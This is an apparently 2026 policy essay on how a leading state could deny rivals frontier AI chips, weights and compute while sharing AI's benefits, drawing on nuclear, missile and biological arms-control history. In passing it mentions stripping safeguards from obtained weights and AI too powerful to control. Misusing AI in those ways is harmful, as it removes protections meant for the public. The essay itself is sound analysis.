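# Withholding frontier AI capability while sharing the benefits of AI

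## What would be withheld, what would be offered, and why separate them

A state that leads in AI can try to keep other states from obtaining the most powerful systems while still letting them use much of what AI produces. For example, a hospital in Jakarta can subscribe to an American AI service that reads chest scans, and its pharmacy can stock a drug that researchers found with AI. But the Indonesian government cannot freely buy the many thousands of specialised chips it would need to train a leading model of its own. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia and four other countries, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

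Capability denial means keeping from others the means to build or run the most powerful AI systems. Benefit sharing means giving others the services, products or income that AI yields, without much changing the balance of power. The leader is the state, with its companies, that is ahead in AI and decides what to withhold and what to offer. It is currently the United States. A rival is a state behind the leader that could still compete for the frontier, which in practice means China. A third country, such as Indonesia, is neither the leader nor a rival. The line is the rule that separates what the leader withholds from what it offers, and it can move. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, began judging licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse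 them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

### How AI is made, and who controls each stage

Production starts with chips, because a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at the forefront of what AI can do, needs an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. The American company Nvidia designs the standard chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90 percent and credited the United States and its democratic allies with more than 90 percent of the value of the whole chip supply chain. A group of friendly states therefore controls this stage, and Washington depends on the others to cooperate. China makes chips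 too, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, judged it several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity.

The chips go into data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. An owner can use the machines or rent them out over the internet. The largest cloud companies are American, but data centers stand in many countries, and a customer who rents compute doesn't have to import chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule extends licensing to data centers that provide significant compute to such customers. Location matters as well as ownership because,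 as Amodei points out, a host government could seize a data center on its soil and run frontier AI there. He rates this danger well below the danger from China, since running a model does not give a state the ability to build a better one.

In the next step, training, the chips process huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until it performs well. Once training ends, these weights are the model, so anyone who has them and enough compute can run it, alter it and strip out its safeguards. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models and keep the weights to themselves. Other developers publish their weights, which nobody can then control. The best of these open models are Chinese and some months behind the American leaders.

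Most people use AI at a later stage, as a hosted service. The user sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on the owner's machines and returns an answer. The owner keeps the weights and can limit what the model will do, refuse a customer or cut off a country. Companies make most of these decisions, though Li observed in *AI's new gatekeepers* (July 2026) that governments increasingly want a say in who may use frontier systems and which capabilities stay restricted. The last stage is the finished product, such as a drug, a diagnosis or a piece of software. Patent holders, sellers and medical regulators control these products, and the AI company may have no control over them.

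A leader can enforce its line at any of these stages. What the recipient keeps varies by stage, in no neat order. Chips and weights stay with whoever has them, while rented compute and hosted services last only as long as the provider allows. A drug also stays with the recipient, but it can't be used to train models, so it is about the safest thing a leader can give away permanently. For most of what lies in between, a benefit that the leader can withdraw makes it easier to keep withholding capability but reassures the recipient less.

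### Reasons to deny

Most statements of the case put the military reason first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to strategy, ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to weapons research and so on. He suggests that a state three years behind the leader might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. In the January essay he adds that such a system might find ways to track nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, in which case even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the weaker side. These are forecasts, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers. He also fears that an autocracy could use AI surveillance and propaganda at home,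 which would remain a concern even without a war.

There is more evidence about cyberattacks. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. He says its hacking ability disrupted cybersecurity worldwide and proved that models are now strategically important tools.

Another reason to withhold capability is to preserve the lead itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule partly because it would help protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A lead in AI may matter more than a lead in most technologies because each generation of models can help design the next. If that effect is strong, a small advantage could grow until nobody can catch up.

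The last reason is to gain time for safety work. A leader with a rival close behind cannot slow down without losing its place. Amodei argues in the January essay that denying the rival chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. By September he was more specific, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

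These reasons call for different lines between what is withheld and what is offered, though their advocates seldom spell this out. If the worry is cyberattack, a hosted service that refuses hacking requests might be enough, and the leader could sell everything else to anyone. If the leader wants to gain time, it needs to slow the rival at the frontier for a limited period, and it can share products generously in the meantime. But if the aim is to stay ahead in power generally, and AI is also the main source of economic power, then anything that makes the rival's factories more productive works against that aim. A leader that cares only about its lead can safely offer very little to China, though it can still offer plenty to Indonesia.

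### Reasons to share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort the motives for sharing into three groups. Some people want faster and more even growth, because better health care, teaching and farming may be slow to reach poor countries without deliberate effort. Others want technological self-determination, so that countries outside the small group of AI producers can build their own systems. This is usually a recipient's motive, and it conflicts with withholding because recipients often want the same capabilities the leader means to withhold. The remaining motives are strategic. A leader that spreads its technology wins partners and customers before China does, and can make access conditional on common safety standards. It can also make everyone safer by sharing defensive tools, such as those for detecting a new pandemic.

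One strategic reason to share the benefits of AI is to reduce the pressure to race. States race partly because they fear the consequences of losing. If the loser would still get the new medicines and economic growth, a state would have less reason to cut corners on safety for the sake of speed. This argument seems sound, but it applies only to the fear of missing those benefits. Sharing them will not do much to reassure a government that fears military inferiority, and denying it chips is likely to increase that fear.

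O'Keefe puts the fairness argument most strongly. He thinks AI tends toward winner-take-all outcomes, in which the first countries to develop it capture an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. He considers it a moral imperative to use those gains to lift the whole world economy. He also thinks sharing them would serve American security by offering an alternative to China's development programmes.

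A leading state might not need a policy for sharing the benefits of AI. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for advanced models are falling quickly. If the market delivers most of the benefits anyway, the leader gains little by officially promising them. They also warn that some arrangements would make recipients dependent on states that could use this dependence as leverage, and add that a leading state might see that as an advantage.

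### Where the proposal comes from

O'Keefe, a legal scholar who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published "Chips for Peace" in July 2024. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while guarding against its dangers. Member states would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. Governments would find the developers concerned by monitoring the largest providers of compute.
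- They would share the benefits of safe systems, with the states that gain most obliged to contribute most, especially to members in the Global South.
- They would coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting the other two commitments, through export controls on chips and cloud computing and through security rules to prevent the theft of weights.

Each commitment supports the others. The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation and export controls, and the controls keep outsiders from racing ahead without safety rules. A member that broke its commitments would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe acknowledged that a member given compute and weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Sharing these is power sharing, because it strengthens the recipient against the giver. He concluded that the benefits must empower recipients and still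 be robust to their defection, but he did not claim to know how to design such benefits. He also acknowledged that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined.

Amodei's version followed in October 2024, in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries that supported its strategy. O'Keefe had written mainly about what members owe one another, whereas Amodei also set terms for adversaries, whose best option would eventually be to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

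The physicist Max Tegmark quoted that passage within weeks and attacked it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West tries to win outright, China will race as well, and both will neglect safety. Since nobody knows how to control AI that matches people at essentially all mental work, he thought both sides would lose if either one built it. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei replied to arguments of this kind that authoritarian states would carry on whatever democracies did, and that denying them chips is what makes caution possible. Who is right depends on whether a shortage of chips slows China more than the prospect of permanent inferiority spurs it on, and neither essay offers evidence that would settle this. Tegmark would also withhold some AI, but from every country. All countries would get "tool AI", systems that people can control and that meet national safety standards,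 and none, including the leader, would build the uncontrollable kind until someone could give quantitative guarantees of its safety.

No group of states has adopted either plan, though parts of both have appeared in American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security described a January 2025 rule, which the next administration soon dropped, as combining new controls on chips and the weights of certain advanced models with easier exports to destinations that raised no security concerns. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the remote-access rule that November, again states both aims of promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes and keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. But adoption in this sense mostly means sales, and nobody has promised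 anything to a foreign hospital that cannot pay. Of O'Keefe's three commitments, the United States has gone furthest with denial.

Amodei still supports denying chips to adversaries, but the rest of his proposal has changed. In the 2026 policy essay, the coalition would share chips freely among its members and refuse them to adversaries, harmonise medical approvals so that AI-enabled drugs reach patients sooner, and gradually admit less like-minded countries that meet its standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he summarised a three-step plan whose international step is to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". None of the three steps offers China a share of the benefits, which had been the incentive in 2024.

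### Four tests

Whether denial and sharing can work as one policy depends on four things. The first is whether the leader can find a stage of production where it can withhold what matters for power and share what matters for welfare. That is harder if the same model that reads medical scans can also help design weapons.

The offer has to be credible. A recipient that gives up building its own systems, or helps deny chips to others, needs reason to believe the service will continue after the next election or dispute.

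Other states have to accept the bargain, or at least not work to undo it. The early signs from Beijing are poor. The day after the Commerce Department issued the November rule, China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and promised countermeasures, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But a protest is easy to make, and what China builds and buys will be better evidence of whether it would settle for less than frontier capability.

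The line between dangerous capability and ordinary benefit also has to last. A rule that separates them in 2026 may separate very little a few years later, because chips improve, training gets cheaper, and open models catch up with the previous year's frontier.

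## Testing whether a technology can be split: theory and earlier attempts

Almost every technology, including AI, has both civilian and military uses, but that alone doesn't determine whether a leader can withhold the military uses and share the civilian ones. Governments have limited warships without closing commercial shipyards, but they have failed to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because almost any manoeuvrable spacecraft could serve as one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared every major weapon technology they could identify and traced much of the difference between such successes and failures to two properties, which they call distinguishability and integration.

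### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, by whether the military version needs its own development process, by how armed forces deploy it, and by how long it would take to convert the civilian version. Battleships score high because merchant ships don't have heavy armour and large guns. Biotechnology scores low because the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). When distinguishability is low, the other side has to know what goes on inside a factory, not just that it exists, so it needs better spies or inspectors with wider access.

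Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper and people find new uses for it. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the country that allows it. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little beyond the nuclear programme. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones could also learn how its commercial drones work and how many military ones the country could build in a war. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about military secrets, then commercial ones.

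If a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, an agreement to limit it needs inspections so intrusive that states refuse them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed so much over time that they count as two cases each, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
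|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with a mix of verification measures. | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States reached agreements in three, by allowing intrusive inspections or by banning only a narrow activity. |
| High integration | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. Most agreements relied on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, and it has no verification. |

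Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it. This is fairly good evidence that the two properties matter. But they coded the cases themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. For one of these, motor vehicles, they don't list even a failed proposal.

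Their best-documented example of the dead zone is space. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could spot a weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses increasingly depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, but they struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose enough to create "an unacceptable risk". Bad relations between the superpowers may also explain the failures, although the same two governments signed a treaty limiting ballistic missiles in June 1979, while the talks on space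 were going badly.

Rockets had moved in the opposite direction, becoming easier to split. By 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet launch sites, but the space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and facilities. A proposed freeze on missiles failed because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections needed to tell the two apart. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still used open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first agreements on strategic arms followed. A technology may therefore become easier or harder to split from one decade to the next.

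### From mutual limits to one-sided denial

The theory is about arms control agreements, in which states accept limits on themselves and then have to check on each other. A state can deny another a technology without its consent. The United States did not ask China to agree to controls on chips, and it can refuse an export licence without inspecting Chinese data centers.

The difference matters a great deal for AI. In the appendix to their study, Vaynman and Volpe code semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the combination found in the dead zone. They say states have never seriously considered an agreement to limit such technologies, and they leave them out of the main data set, partly because states gain so little from mutual restraint. Yet American denial has gone furthest with advanced chips. A technology unsuited to mutual restraint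 can still suit denial, provided a few cooperative countries control the supply.

Some of the theory still applies when suppliers withhold a technology. Vaynman and Volpe count export-control groups as arms control agreements because the suppliers have to agree among themselves. Each member gives up sales it could have made, and the cheater is the member that sells, not the outsider that buys. Vaynman and Volpe caution that alliance relations may matter more in these groups than in other arms control agreements.

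Distinguishability also matters to a leader acting alone, but only if it wants to share. A leader that offers chips or models for civilian use has to know where they end up and what people do with them, whereas one that refuses all access does not need to tell a hospital from a weapons laboratory. If the leader makes inspection a condition of sale, the recipient faces the problem of disclosure, because foreign auditors could learn about the recipient's companies and perhaps its armed forces.

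High integration also has an effect that the theory doesn't cover. The more widely people use a technology, the more customers the leader turns away by withholding it, and the more the recipient loses by going without it. The recipient then has a stronger reason to build its own version.

### Nuclear energy: a line drawn by purpose, then by stage

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953 led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their civilian facilities. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" and committed the parties to the fullest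 possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

The treaty separated uses by purpose. It banned weapons but left states free to enrich uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and to reprocess used fuel (extracting the plutonium). Both activities can supply a power station or a bomb, so a state could legally do much of the work towards a weapon. American officials knew this. A 1968 State Department study quoted by Vaynman and Volpe concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb.

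Inspections were necessary because civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were hard to distinguish. Low integration made them tolerable, since they would reveal little outside the nuclear programme. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about other military secrets. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

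India, which has never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. The suppliers had relied on India's promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and they could not take the equipment back.

The main exporters responded by moving the line between what they shared and what they restricted. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which American diplomats singled out enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water as the most sensitive parts of the technology. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the other exporters would accept only a general call for restraint in selling these, but all agreed to require international inspection of what they exported. The United States went further on its own. Miller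 (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that in the 1970s it wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or tightened the safeguards on them. From 1978 it exported only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

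In practice, suppliers came to sell reactors and fuel but hold back the plants that make the fuel. Article IV still recognises the wider right, so this second line depends on the exporters' restraint, and recipients have never fully agreed to it. It gives exporters leverage, because a government that starts a weapons programme risks losing its fuel and, with it, part of its electricity. Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes in 2017, but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. This dependence also worries honest customers, so governments later set up an international fuel bank to reduce it.

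### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Political scientists disagree about whether this sharing was safe. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann reported that even less sensitive assistance, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors, raised the likelihood of both.

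Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published responses to the article in *Correspondence* (2010). According to Miller's summary, Kroenig's own research links proliferation to sensitive assistance in particular. That finding would support the suppliers' decision to concentrate on a few stages of production, whereas Fuhrmann's suggests that this approach leaves much of the danger in place.

Miller's own results point the other way from Fuhrmann's. He concluded that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons or, once they sought them, to get them. He counted 28 states that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009, among them Japan, Sweden and both Germanys. Of the 17 that sought weapons after 1954, seven had no energy programme at the time. The other ten had one, but it began before the weapons programme in only five (Argentina,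 Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and Miller doubts whether Iran belongs on the list. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons programme began.

Miller's finding of no significant effect does not show that the effect is zero. An advocacy article, CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, pointed out that in Miller's study the yearly probability of starting a weapons programme was more than twice as high in countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction. So few countries have ever sought the bomb that a doubling can easily fall short of statistical significance. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that such studies are fragile in general because there are few successful cases and governments hide when their programmes began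 and ended. It is also hard to tell whether assistance leads to weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements. That would produce a correlation like Fuhrmann's even if the assistance itself had little effect.

The two studies also measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements to share technology and knowledge, while Miller counts programmes to generate electricity. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, so it clearly illustrates the danger Fuhrmann describes but is not evidence that power stations are dangerous. Sharing electricity technology under supervision probably carried a modest risk, and sharing research equipment and expertise a larger one.

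Miller gives much of the credit to supervision. Energy programmes bring foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies into a country, and they make sanctions more painful. He suggests that early fears about civilian nuclear power did not come true partly because they led governments to take precautions that worked. But supervision of civilian plants can miss secret ones. In 1983 the CIA identified no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country could have a bomb by the 1990s only if it got a large reactor from abroad. Iraq was turning to secret enrichment instead, and was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War exposed the effort.

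### Missiles: an assurance to space programmes

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding among exporters. Its guidelines are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. This condition removes much of the assurance, because a rocket powerful enough to put a satellite into orbit could also, with changes, deliver a warhead. The assurance is also weaker than Article IV because the exporters did not promise to help anyone's space programme.

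The regime separates uses mainly by performance. Members start from a presumption that they will refuse to export any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, including space launchers. They decide on less sensitive items case by case. Members can still launch another country's satellite on their own rockets, so that country can get a weather or communications satellite into orbit without learning how to build a launcher.

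Vaynman and Volpe code long-range rockets since 1970 as one of the technologies whose military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart. But the signs that identify a missile, such as a silo or a mobile launcher, appear only once the recipient has built and deployed it, which is too late to help a company decide whether to sell a rocket motor. India and Israel both used solid-fuel motors from their civilian space programmes to advance their long-range missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe note similar worries about Iran. An AI leader deciding what to release likewise has to judge what the recipient could do later, and evidence of misuse may arrive after the transfer.

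India's experience also shows the drawbacks of drawing the line broadly. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and its Russian supplier over a sale of cryogenic engines. These engines are poorly suited to missiles that must always be ready, because crews have to load their extremely cold liquid fuel shortly before launch. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines without the technology for making them. India then developed its own and first flew one successfully in 2014. The denial probably delayed India's heavier launchers by years, and it did not prevent the country from building long-range missiles by other means. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016.

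### Biology: a promise of exchange and a club of exporters

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also separates permitted from forbidden activity by purpose. It allows states to hold germs and toxins only in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Article X commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. The convention created no agency or budget to deliver this exchange and no inspectors to check how recipients used what they received.

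Vaynman and Volpe explain that negotiators left verification out of the convention because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory. The Soviet Union then violated the convention by building a large weapons programme, which other states found hard to detect. American officials had seen little military value in biological weapons and seem to have assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat.

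In 1985 a small group of countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. Iran and a number of other developing countries objected. They argued that they had accepted the obligations of the Biological Weapons Convention, and that a group outside the treaty was now refusing them the exchange that Article X promised. Some wanted the group to dissolve, or wanted all the convention's members to review its refusals. The exporters replied that Article III required them to control what they sold and that they blocked very little legitimate trade. The convention doesn't settle which article prevails when a fermenter could be used for either peaceful work or weapons, so both sides could claim to be following it.

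The quarrel continued through the negotiations for a verification protocol, which broke down after the United States rejected a draft in 2001. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls among the causes. Integration had also made inspection harder to accept. Diplomats wrote the convention before scientists had developed genetic engineering. According to Vaynman and Volpe, regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs by 2000, and drug companies had research they did not want outsiders to see.

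Chemical weapons complicate this explanation. Chemistry, like biology, has military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, is widely used in civilian industry, and supplies weapons with only a narrow military role. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could persuade the chemical industry to cooperate because it was mature, already heavily regulated, and had fewer secrets to lose. This is plausible, but it means that the outcome also depended on how much companies had to hide, not just on the two properties. In that respect, frontier AI developers look more like biotechnology companies than chemical manufacturers.

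### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". Military systems will probably look like civilian ones because any sign of their purpose is hidden in the code, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. As AI spreads through other military and commercial systems, states will refuse that access. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate how states use AI than what AI they possess, although a violation would then become known only after it had done damage.

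This judgement goes beyond their evidence, because their data set excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also treat AI as a single thing and ask about agreements between states. But a leader in AI that wants to withhold frontier capability while sharing the benefits needs to know how the stages of production compare.

**Large chip clusters.** A cluster of many thousands of chips is a conspicuous industrial site that needs a lot of power and cooling. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from China, because energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would all reveal it.

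However, finding a cluster does not show what it is used for. Daley notes that the same machines may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector trying to tell these uses apart could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. American intelligence had the same difficulty in 1962, when it knew where the Soviet launch sites were but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile force.

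*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. A rule about what clusters may be used for would therefore work poorly. Denying access to them is much more workable, because chips are physical, scarce and countable, and a leader can limit how many a buyer gets without knowing what the buyer intends.

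**General models** are the hardest stage to split. The weights are a file that looks the same whoever holds it. The developer trains one model for all its customers, and a user can turn it from civilian to military work with a new instruction or some extra training. Distinguishability is about as low as it can be by all four of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, and integration is high and rising. Chips are easy to control because they are scarce, but anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that a rival that steals the weights could close much of the gap cheaply. India's reactor is the closest of the three precedents, because the recipient kept the equipment and gave only a promise about its use.

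**Narrow tools.** A narrow tool is a model for one kind of task, and whether its benefits can be separated from its dangers depends on the task. A model that reads chest scans has few other uses and would be hard to turn into a weapon. A model that designs proteins could help make a vaccine or a toxin, so it raises the same difficulties as biology. Software that steers a delivery drone around obstacles could also steer an armed one. A leader could share many such tools safely, but it must assess them one by one, much as the missile and biology exporters do with their lists of equipment.

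**Finished products**, such as drugs and medical diagnoses, are easy to distinguish from weapons, and the recipient can't recover the model from them. Sharing at this stage is the closest to supplying another country with electricity from a reactor or launching a satellite for it. Software is a partial exception, because a program that AI has written may be as adaptable as any other program.

### Can the outputs be split if the model can't?

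*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, arguing that the two are the same technology in different settings. By contrast, it classes nuclear technology as separable at the enrichment stage.

Nuclear technology and AI differ less than that contrast suggests, because an enrichment plant can also make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Vaynman and Volpe therefore class nuclear technology as one whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. Governments created the separation themselves by withholding some plants and inspecting others. The fact that civilian and military AI are the same technology does not rule out a similar arrangement. The paper also describes AI as unobservable software with low barriers to entry. That description fits a copied model much better than the computing cluster that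 trained it.

The objection does hold for the general model itself, because nobody can hand over its ability to read scans without also handing over its ability to plan attacks. But a leader can run the model on its own machines and share only the outputs. Similarly, a country can use nuclear electricity, which can't be turned into a bomb, without owning an enrichment plant.

How well this reply works depends on who chooses the output. If the leader chooses, and offers a drug or a flood forecast, the reply is convincing. If the leader offers a general model as a hosted service, the user chooses. A request to find weaknesses in software may come from the people who maintain it or from someone planning to attack it, and the useful answer is the same. The problem of distinguishability then applies to the request instead of the model. The provider has an advantage that Canada lacked with CIRUS,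 since it can examine each request, refuse it, or end the service, but it will still refuse some legitimate requests and fulfill some harmful ones.

Much military work is the same as civilian work. Armies need translation, accounting, maintenance schedules and supply planning, and a provider cannot recognise a soldier's request for these if the soldier hides their identity. A leader that wants to limit a rival's power in general would have to refuse these services too, or accept that some of the benefit will reach the rival's army.

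Recipient countries may not accept AI's outputs alone as a fair share. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a right to produce nuclear energy as well as to use it, and Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention promises equipment and information. India wanted the technology for making cryogenic engines and got only the engines. The Indonesian government might object to receiving drugs found by a model that stays in the United States, even if patients in Jakarta lose nothing. Finished products would not teach its engineers to build AI or protect the country if the supply stopped.

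## Drawing the line in chips and rented compute

A seller can't tell from a chip what the buyer will do with it, so a government that controls chips has to restrict them by criteria other than intended use. The United States has tried speed, buyer, age and quantity, and it changed its approach several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

### A limit on speed

The simplest rule bans the sale of any chip above a certain speed. US rules measure speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is about half as fast, so its TPP is practically the same. One test for a controlled chip is a TPP of 4,800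 or more, according to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Even Nvidia's A100, from 2020, exceeds that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first limits of this kind on China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. It said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its armed forces. But a limit on chip speed withholds fast chips from everyone in the country, so a Chinese hospital loses access along with the army. Both can still buy slower chips and make up the difference by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and more time to pass data between chips.

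Manufacturers also design chips to fit under the limit. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's, but gave it faster memory. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, whereas a finished model answering users spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models. A limit on arithmetic speed can partly separate training from running models, but it can't separate civilian from military work, because armies also run finished models.

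Chips are also smuggled. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is around a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, but even a tenth as many chips would be enough for several large training clusters.

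### Licensing by buyer

A leader can instead decide who may buy. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China). The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singaporean-owned company there. This allows much more civilian use than a ban on a whole country would. Restricted companies can still get access to the chips by hiding their parent behind shell companies, or by buying or renting the chips from a legitimate buyer.

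In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers and limited how much compute most of them could import. The rule made an exception for small buyers. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* gives the limit as 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered that amount no significant risk to national security. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without that control, a country that had used up its chip quota could have imported a finished frontier model and run it on the chips it had.

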